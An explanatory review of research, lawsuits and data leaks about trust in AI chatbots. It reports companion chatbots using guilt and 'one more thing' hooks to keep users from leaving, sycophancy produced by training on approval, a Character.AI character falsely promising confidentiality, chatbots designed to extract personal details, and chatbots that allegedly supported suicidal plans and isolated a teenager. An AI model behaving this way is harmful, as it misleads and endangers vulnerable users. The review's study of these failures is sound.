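A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence on enjoyment. It compared the "one more thing" line with an ordinary goodbye after five or 15 minutes of chat, and the line worked about equally well after both. Among those who had chatted for 15 minutes, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57. Random assignment shows these effects directly, whereas mediation analysis depends on correlations between feelings and behaviour. Curious participants did tend to enjoy themselves more, so some people who stayed were presumably having a good time, but the line didn't cause their enjoyment.

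### Which tactics made people want to leave

In the final experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app from a fictional company and read a single goodbye and reply. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but only restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond made them more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. Fear of missing out, which had kept people longest, did not detectably increase either inclination.

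People often stay with products they say they would drop. Saying they would leave was also unusually easy in this experiment, because participants had known the app for only about a minute and had no companion to lose. Even after the neutral reply, intention to leave averaged 45.6, which suggests that many participants did not much want the app in the first place.

The experiment did not measure trust either. Seeing a chatbot as manipulative presumably lowers trust in its benevolence, but a user could think a companion is manipulative and still depend on it. Participants also put some of the blame on the company. Their average rating of whether it should be liable was 58 out of 100 after the neutral reply and about 76 after either restraint or emotional neglect.

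People seem to be worse at spotting manipulation while it is happening than when a researcher asks about it. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out, although participants did rate such messages as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Both can be true if people recognise the manipulation on reflection but not while they are wondering what the chatbot's "one more thing" might be. A 2026 summary of the research supports this reading, and De Freitas (2026), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity influences people less when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

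People who notice a problem with a chatbot may keep using it if they have no other source of support. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, some through a four-week diary. Participants described one-sided validation and dependency but kept using the assistants, often because therapy was too expensive or they did not want to burden their friends. They also described benefits. The researchers recruited only active users, so the sample excluded anyone who had noticed the same problems and quit.

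### How training on approval produces flattery

People like sycophancy, which makes it much harder to resist than a clingy goodbye and is partly why chatbots learn it. In a common form of training, raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model gives agreement a higher score whether or not it is warranted.

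Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in the chatbot. If raters pick an agreeable answer over an equally good critical one 55% of the time, the agreeable answer scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in the standard model of such choices. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how strongly the developers hold the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree about 88% of the time afterwards. Real training is messier, but it can exaggerate a preference in the same way.

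In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training for immediate user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. They add that companies have little incentive to correct this, because sycophancy encourages people to use the product.

The best-known failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained of excessive validation. OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. In a post-mortem quoted by Vecchione and colleagues, the company acknowledged that the problem "was not treated as a launch-blocking safety concern". OpenAI later retired GPT-4o altogether, which distressed some users who were attached to it.

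The episode shows that people can notice flattery and object to it. But those users had the unusual advantage of being able to compare the chatbot with its behaviour a week earlier. Someone whose chatbot has always been a little too agreeable cannot make that comparison.

### Flattery and trust

Publicity about sycophancy has focused on severe cases, such as the reinforcement of delusions, but Cheng and colleagues studied ordinary advice. They first used three sets of prompts to compare how often people and 11 language models endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do.

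On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points, judging by the labels on the researchers' chart. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

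The second set was 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third set described potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

For the general and harmful prompts, these rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, so they do not mean that models endorsed nearly half of all the harmful actions put to them. On the general requests, a typical model had 885 scored answers out of 3,027. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the ambiguous replies in other ways.

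The scores also come from an earlier generation of models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash among the 11 models, which were tested between March and August 2025. The companies have since released newer models, which could be better or worse. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's 2026 survey, about a third of users found their chatbot too agreeable at times. This suggests that the problem persists, but a survey of users can't show how the current models would score on the same tests.

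Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people on how sycophancy affects users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

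After that live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a critical one.

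Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more. In the live conversation, their trust in its performance was 8% higher, their moral trust was 9% higher, and they were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Performance trust corresponds roughly to trust in ability. Moral trust combines integrity and benevolence, and includes ratings of whether the chatbot is truthful and has goodwill. The sycophantic chatbot therefore scored higher on a scale that includes truthfulness, although it had been instructed to approve of people regardless of what they had done.

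But Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so the difference in trust could reflect a gain from flattery, a loss from criticism, or both. They left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

Their results also show that distrust may not protect people. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written every reply. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. A user who says she is sceptical of a chatbot's opinion may still come away surer that she was right.

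### Flattery compared with neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They generated an ordinary reply with GPT-4o, then used the model again to remove any validating language. Their five studies involved 3,075 people in the United States.

In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do some harm. Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one, and had stronger intentions to act on its advice. The researchers did not call any of their measures trust, but intending to act on doubtful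 advice comes close to it. These results suggest that the higher trust in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was not entirely a reaction to criticism.

Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that easy understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In their analysis, lower satisfaction was associated with a smaller gap between how well participants felt understood by the chatbot and by people. Both effects are small, and the satisfaction result especially needs replication because the researchers had planned that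 measure as exploratory.

A separate study of 592 people suggests how this could begin. Compared with the neutral group, participants who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked it through enough. These effects were small too, but they suggest one way flattery could make people less likely to hear a second opinion.

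People also choose flattery when they have an alternative. In the last study, 500 participants tried all three chatbots without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep using. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. A sizeable minority therefore seems to want an honest opinion, at least in a short trial. Letting users choose a chatbot's style would help this minority more than the majority.

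### When warmth makes a chatbot less reliable

Sycophancy is distinct from a friendly manner. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeing with people changed how right they thought they were, but making replies warmer and more human-like did not. But training a chatbot to be warm can also make it more sycophantic.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer positive intent. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

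The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on medical questions. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to endorse a false belief the user had stated. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models confirm that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

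To check whether the extra training was to blame, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models performed about as well as the originals, or better. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest model on one test, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

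A chatbot's warmth encourages people to think it has their interests at heart, but training it to be warm can make its answers less accurate, especially when the user is sad. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort would then trust it more when it deserves less trust.

The trade-off between warmth and accuracy may not be inevitable. All five models date from 2024, and large companies may use more sophisticated training. Simply instructing a model to be warm produced smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, though they did not test this.

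### Does manipulation require intent?

De Freitas and colleagues call the farewell messages manipulative without knowing how they arose. A developer may have instructed the companions to keep users from leaving, or the behavior may be a side effect of training. The researchers leave open whether the designers know about it.

Manipulation arguably requires intent. In ordinary speech, a manipulative person is trying to get something, and a baby whose crying keeps a parent in the room is not manipulating anyone. Without a requirement like this, the word could cover any influence that involves emotion, including a sad song. Intent also affects blame, since a company that instructs its chatbot to make people feel guilty has done something worse than one that failed to test for it.

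But requiring intent would exclude many relevant cases. It is doubtful whether a chatbot intends anything, and training for engagement can favour pleading even if nobody at the company chose it. Users face the same pressure whether or not anyone intended it. A company's intent is also hard to prove, and a company that discovers the behaviour and keeps it because it is profitable bears responsibility for it.

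It seems best to define manipulation by how the influence works, and to use intent to decide how much blame the company deserves. By that definition, the pleading companion is manipulative whether or not anyone planned the plea. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that dark patterns, meaning designs that work against the user, can be any interaction that nudges people in a direction that puts the company's interests first. That is too broad to define manipulation, because an honest discount also nudges people to spend. The US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, which De Freitas and colleagues quote, is closer because it refers to "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy".

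This also separates manipulation from ordinary warmth. The ordinary goodbye in the first farewell experiment warmly wished people a calm and peaceful day and left them free to go. A rough test is whether an influence would still work if the user understood exactly how it worked. Someone who knows that a company designed a chatbot to be kind can still take comfort in a kind reply, but the promise of "one more thing" stops working once the user realises that it is only there to keep them talking.

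Sycophancy can be manipulative, but it isn't always. A man who asks for a pep talk before an interview knows that he is getting encouragement. But if a woman wants an honest judgement of whether she was unfair to her sister, and the chatbot presents automatic agreement as that judgement, it undermines her attempt to think the matter through, even if she leaves the conversation pleased. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might turn away from sycophantic chatbots once they could see the sycophancy, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise proves insincere. Their experiments did not test this, because participants learned of the sycophancy only after rating their trust.

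## What happens to trust when private conversations are exposed?

Unlike a manipulative message, an exposed database is invisible to the users whose conversations it stores. Since 2025, several companion apps and one very popular assistant app have exposed users' chats or sexual prompts. In late 2026, the bankrupt company behind Character.AI put its app up for auction along with its users' chat histories. Journalists and courts have documented these events fairly well, but nobody seems to have measured how they affected users' trust.

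### Why the records are so sensitive

People who rely on a chatbot emotionally tend to write to it when they are upset, and over time their messages become a dated record, in their own words, of what upset them. A chat history may show who had an affair and what the user thought about it, whereas a search for a divorce lawyer shows only that someone looked for one. The record can also include people who never agreed to be discussed. Chiu and Foote interviewed one companion chatbot user who had talked about what was going on in the lives of family and friends.

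The chat record grows more intimate as the user becomes attached to the companion. Another interviewee began with basic facts and shared more as the companion came to seem more human, and a third said it was easy to overshare by mistake. Several were more guarded with general-purpose assistants, and one described ChatGPT as a "very intelligent box" to put information into. Assistants' records can still do harm if exposed, because participants in the British experiment were fairly comfortable disclosing things whatever the chatbot's manner.

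Companies also have a reason to keep these records for a long time, because a companion is worse if it forgets last month's conversations. Chiu and Foote's interviewees saw their past conversations as the foundation of the relationship. Companies may add sensitive records of their own, for example when they review chats for safety and mark some users as at risk.

Removing names gives limited protection. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology says many people do not realise how easily detailed chats over several months can identify them. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees made a similar mistake, worrying about photographs but thinking text was fine to share because it could not really be traced.

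### How conversations have leaked

The best-documented leaks took little skill to find. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that Cybernews researchers found exposed data from Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps from the same Hong Kong developer. The apps sent their data through a server running Kafka, a program that passes streams of data between parts of a service. The server had no password or other access control, so anyone who knew its address could read users' private messages and see their photographs and purchases. The developer had earned more than $1 million from the apps, and securing the server would mostly have meant changing its settings.

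Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper" app, which passes users' messages to models made by other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but stores the conversations itself. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a security researcher known as Harry got into the app's database because Firebase, Google's service for running apps and storing their data, was misconfigured. The error made it easy for an outsider to pass as an authorised user. The files held complete chat histories, the time of each chat and the name each user had given the chatbot. Some users had asked for help writing suicide notes.

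The developer, Codeway, fixed the problem in all its apps within hours of hearing about it, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). But Harry reportedly found the same kind of fault in 103 of 200 iPhone apps scanned, so a user who left Chat & Ask AI because of the leak could easily have moved to another app with the same problem. Weak app code can also expose data, for example when a developer leaves a database key inside the app, where anyone who inspects the app's code can find it.

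The size of the Chat & Ask AI leak is uncertain. Harry reported access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, but extracted and analysed a sample of one million. The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users*, an AI-generated summary of work by the security group CovertLabs, gives 406 million records from more than 18 million users. Some of the difference may come from counting records instead of messages.

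Less is known about two breaches of sexual companion services, described in *Cuties AI Data Breach* (2026) and *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026) on Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether a leak includes their email address. Neither entry gives a cause or mentions conversations. The Cuties AI entry dates the breach to March 2026 in its description but to March 2025 in its overview. According to the entry, the data ended up on a public hacking forum. The material consisted of the prompts people had written to generate sexual images, with links to the results.

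| Service | Cause | People affected | Exposed material | Details that could identify users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat | Server without access controls | Over 400,000 | 43 million messages, over 600,000 images and videos | IP addresses and device identifiers |
| Chat & Ask AI | Misconfigured database | Over 25 million, by the researcher's count | 300 million messages | Whatever users revealed in their chats |
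| Cuties AI | Not stated | About 144,000 | Image prompts, links to images, a stated sexual preference | Email addresses and display names |
| My Lovely AI | Not stated | About 106,000 | Image prompts and links to images | Email addresses, and a few Discord and X usernames |

The number of people affected by a leak is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Chat & Ask AI exposed about 12 messages per user on average, while the two companion apps exposed more than 100 per user, along with intimate pictures. The two smallest breaches tied sexual material to email addresses, which makes blackmail much easier. Have I Been Pwned reduces this danger a little by letting only the verified owner of an address look it up in these breaches, so people can't search for a spouse's address.

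Researchers found and reported the first two leaks, and criminals may never have copied the data. But Malwarebytes points out that nobody can be sure the researchers found it before criminals did. Users would therefore have to decide how worried to be without knowing whether anyone had read their messages.

### Trusting the chatbot and distrusting the company

Chiu and Foote's 15 interviews help explain why people confide in a chatbot even when they distrust its maker. A companion chatbot can't gossip to the user's friends, so it is safer than a person in that respect, and users are mistaken only when they assume the company is safer too.

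Some interviewees were sceptical of that company, and one had read up on the privacy rules from the first day. Others assumed that it would use their data sensibly. There was also resignation, with one interviewee remarking that "my data is probably not as important in the long run". Some had at first felt more comfortable with smaller providers, such as Replika and Character.AI, than with the big technology firms, though interviewees also doubted whether small companies were stable and could afford good security. The interviews took place in early 2025, more than a year and a half before Character.AI's bankruptcy.

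Most interviewees felt in control of what they typed but had little confidence that they could remove it later. One assumed that the company would keep a copy of any chat they deleted. Precautions such as a false name or a separate email address therefore made sense, but they would not have hidden the IP addresses and device identifiers in the Chattee Chat leak. They also don't help much if someone who already knows the user reads the chat and recognises the story.

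A few interviewees felt that they and their companion jointly owned their conversations, which Chiu and Foote call "simulated co-ownership". Friends who share a secret can agree on who else may hear it, and each can hold the other to the agreement. A chatbot can produce the words of such an agreement, but the company decides what happens to the data. One interviewee was happy for the companion to share their conversations "with whatever tech family she feels comfortable with". This interviewee's affection for the chatbot seems to have increased their trust in the company too, so trust in the chatbot and trust in the company are not always separate.

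A belief in privacy may also help people come to trust a chatbot. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a diary study in which 26 university students used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each. The students saved screenshots of moments that mattered to them and gave weekly interviews. Eighteen formed at least a light bond with one of the chatbots. Private, nonjudgmental conversation was one of six themes that explained why bonds did or did not form, and participants consistently described it as essential to building trust.

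The study combines privacy and not feeling judged into one theme, so it can't separate their effects. The participants volunteered because they were interested in mental health chatbots, and both products mostly used scripted conversation at the time (2022 and 2023). Still, if people trust a chatbot partly because they think the conversation is confidential, a leak should damage trust in the chatbot as well as in the company. Whether it does may depend on how the user explains the leak. Someone who blames the company for losing their chats could go on trusting the companion, because the companion itself didn't expose them.

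### Chatbots that draw out personal information

A dishonest operator can also exploit people's sense of safety with a chatbot. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 participants. Chatbots that the researchers had designed to elicit personal details obtained significantly more personal information than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective designs drew on the social side of disclosure while keeping participants' sense of risk low.

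People can be wary when a chatbot bluntly asks for their address, but a sympathetic conversation gives them less reason for suspicion. However, the participants were in a study and may have expected the researchers to protect their answers. They might be more careful with an unknown app, or less careful with a companion chatbot they had talked to for a year.

A chatbot can collect data without a security breach by manipulating users into handing it over. This manipulation is a safety failure, and better database security would not prevent it. It could also make a later leak worse by adding details that users would otherwise have kept private.

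### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also pass on private conversations when it is sold. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells what it owns. At least seven families had sued the company over suicides or mental health harms that they attributed to its chatbots, and Smalley reports that these lawsuits had hastened its financial decline.

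Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims, but did not want the app. The company therefore looked for another buyer for the app and its accounts. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million accounts in the United States, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors.

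The states' attorneys general say the chats include conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, as well as sexual exchanges between AI characters and children. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds that each chat would come with the user's profile and IP address, along with a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Those scores may have helped the company notice people in trouble, but another company could use them to label the same people unstable.

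#### What users had been led to expect

Character.AI's privacy policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the transfer of personal information if the company was sold. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The office asked the company to show what earlier versions had disclosed and how it had told users about the changes.

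The chatbot's own answers were much less ambiguous. The same office quoted it describing itself as "a safe, confidential space" to a user who asked whether conversations were private. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that promised testers from two consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". Few people read a privacy policy before a late-night conversation, and asking the chatbot is a natural way to check. A false answer is itself a safety failure because it encourages people to disclose more than they would if they knew the truth. It also undermines trust in the chatbot's integrity if the user finds out.

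#### What the states asked for and what the contract contained

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.ai and its data. They wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The standard contract that the company filed on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

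On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The company first asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but later identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the signed contract went into more detail about users than the standard form. Character Technologies made promises about privacy consents, age checks and minors, but these would lapse once the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for after that. The deal also depended on a court order that would let chats and account data move without further consent, protect the buyer from liability for users' past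 interactions with the chatbots, and impose no duties on the buyer that it had not accepted.

*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the proposed terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They also asked it to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and deny it the $350,000 fee it would collect if another bidder won. They argued that state law barred the company from selling such data and that a buyer could not take over the platform without the safeguards required by consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws.

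The attorneys general and Saubestre seem to disagree about how far the old privacy policy would protect users. Saubestre said in October that a buyer would be bound by it but could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for an incentive. The attorneys general said in November that the buyer would not have to follow it, and Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, states that the buyer would not be obliged to honour requests to delete data. Saubestre spoke before the contract was signed, which may explain the difference. How well users are protected will depend largely on the judge's order. On 18 November, Lucy Thomson became the case's consumer privacy ombudsman, whose role is to advise the court on such questions.

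The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on certain kinds of sensitive data. Jones, who supports a pause in the sale, explains that deleting chats may not be enough because a model can retain personal information from its training data, and people can sometimes recover it. Even if they can't, the company has still benefited from conversations it may have had no right to use. There is precedent for a stronger remedy. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission required WW International and its Kurbo programme to destroy models built with data from children under 13.

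#### How matters stand

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The winning bid was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). As of early December, the sale still needs court approval. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

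The announcement also said that the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. This concession meets much of the states' minimum demand, but perhaps not all of it. The attorneys general wanted protection for chats that people wrote when they were minors. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, so some of the teenagers who wrote them will have since turned 18. As worded, the concession does not clearly cover them, or children who gave a false age. It also leaves open what happens to models trained on minors' conversations.

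The company denies that the deal is a sale of data. It says that Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to run it, and that chat histories are moving so that users can keep their accounts and characters without interruption. This is a serious argument, because for an attached user who fears losing those conversations, a new owner could be much better than a shutdown. The company also says in a blog post that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but this is weaker than a commitment in a contract or court order, and the contract signed in November did not include one. The terms have changed since then, as the concession on minors shows, so the final version could be stricter.

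Saubestre suggests that customers should at least have to opt in, which would address much of the concern on both sides. Adults who wanted to keep their companion could agree to the transfer. People who had left long ago would probably not reply, so their chats would stay out of the sale. Creditors would lose money if fewer accounts made the platform less valuable, and attached users who missed the message would lose their companion.

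If the court approves the sale, the buyer will have lawful access, so this would not be a security failure. But someone who believed a chatbot's promise of confidentiality may feel as betrayed by the sale as by a hack, and perhaps more so, because the company chose to sell.

### Do people disclose less, or leave?

There is no good evidence on whether users confide less in chatbots or stop using them after a leak. The reports on the four leaks give no figures for deleted accounts or changes in what people wrote. Neither Chiu and Foote's interviews nor Xu and colleagues' diaries covered the same users before and after a leak.

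Researchers have measured stated concern and some self-reported precautions, as in the American survey of trust in privacy, the French survey of intentions to share, and the My AI users' accounts of holding back. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees traced a worry about misuse to earlier online security breaches, yet was still willing to let AI companies use personal information to improve their products. None of this shows what the same people would do after reading that their own chatbot had leaked conversations.

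There are several reasons to expect a small effect. Many users will never hear about the leak. Those who do may already have assumed that companies lose data, and the resigned interviewees no longer had strong expectations of privacy. The comfort of a conversation is also immediate, while the harm from a leak is uncertain and may come years later. And a user who has nobody else to talk to would lose a lot by leaving.

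The effect could be much larger for people who can recognize themselves in the leaked data. A woman who receives a blackmail message quoting her own chats has a very different experience from someone who reads that an app exposed 300 million messages. The interviews suggest that many people would first withhold more identifying details, and would stop the conversations only later, if at all. Withholding details would protect them only partly, since the stories they tell can still identify them.

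A proper test would compare people who learn that their chats were leaked with similar users whose chats were not. Researchers would need records from before and after the news, showing how often people returned, how much they disclosed and whether they deleted old conversations. They would also need to ask separately about trust in the chatbot and trust in the company, because users could lose trust in one but not the other.

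Character.AI may offer a rough version of this. According to the bankruptcy filings, it had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. If those figures fell sharply after the sale, it would suggest that people were leaving, though not necessarily because they feared the new owner. Some might have left because of the lawsuits or because they expected the app to close.

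## What happens when a trusted chatbot responds harmfully to someone in distress?

A chatbot's harmful reply can change what users do next, especially if they trust the chatbot enough to act on it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In both cases, the alleged harm depended on the user following the advice.

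Trust in a chatbot can also weaken the effect of other people's objections, the usual check on bad advice. Patients give a doctor's warning less weight if they trust the chatbot more, or if it has already cast doubt on the doctor. After the disagreement, they may go back to the chatbot for comfort and get the same bad advice. Researchers can't ethically give suicidal people dangerous advice to see who follows it, so the evidence for this pattern comes mainly from individual cases and from experiments on milder advice, such as the one in which flattery made people more willing to act on what a chatbot told them.

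*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, argues that people who depend on a chatbot emotionally may struggle to tell when to doubt its replies. But it also cites a study of general-knowledge questions in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious. At least on questions of fact, people may therefore be persuaded more by trust in a chatbot's ability than by a sense that it is a person.

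### When a chatbot misses or worsens suicidal distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT responded harmfully, and many of these users may have received good replies. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users credit chatbots with reducing their suicidal thoughts.

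*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) summarises the family's allegations in the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. The family says Raine began using ChatGPT for homework, and that when he started to express suicidal thoughts, it responded with empathy and encouraged him to share more. Eventually, they allege, it supported his plans, gave him practical help and discouraged him from talking to the people he loved.

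According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT to acknowledge a suicidal user's feelings and direct the person to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. These steps look much like good support, but a counsellor could also assess the person and involve someone else. At that time, OpenAI's staff reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others, but the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to respect users' privacy. If a suicidal user ignored ChatGPT's advice to seek help, nobody else might know about the crisis.

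A chatbot can also miss the danger. People do not always state suicidal intent plainly, and a message that would alarm a parent can read like part of a story. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had already shared suicidal thoughts with a Character.AI companion, according to his family's lawsuit. In his last message he asked about coming home to it, and the companion affectionately told him to do so. Such a reply is in character on a companion app, where romance and role-play are normal.

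Automatic filters are a second line of defence, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its filters sometimes let through replies they should have blocked, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was. The right reply is also not always obvious. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations for the company agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

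### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI has also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In its example, the chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

A language model bases each reply on its training and on the conversation so far. At the start there is little conversation, so training largely determines the reply. After a hundred messages in which the user has complained about a doctor and the chatbot has sympathised, another sympathetic reply becomes the most natural continuation. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Hengesbach and Winters explained that "what is natural is swayed by what's already been said".

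Developers may not notice the problem if they test their models on short conversations. Dohnány and colleagues point out that safety tests often use fixed sets of brief simulated exchanges, while real conversations can go on for days. Filters that look for openly dangerous replies can also miss a slow drift if no single message is alarming.

Starting a new chat doesn't necessarily help, because the chatbot may not have access to warning signs from earlier conversations. A question that would be worrying in light of those conversations can look harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this with "safety summaries", short notes about earlier risk that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time.

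The company reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations after its latest changes, and by 39% across separate conversations with the model that was then ChatGPT's default. It gave no starting rates, so these figures do not show how many failures remain. In October 2025, it had reported that its models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A 95% rate can't rise by 50%, so the two results must come from different tests or different ways of counting.

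### Characters that posed as therapists

Hengesbach and Winters saw safeguards weaken in tests they published in January 2026 for two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. One researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressant and their psychiatrist. The researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular Character.AI characters, four presented as therapists and one as a psychiatrist.

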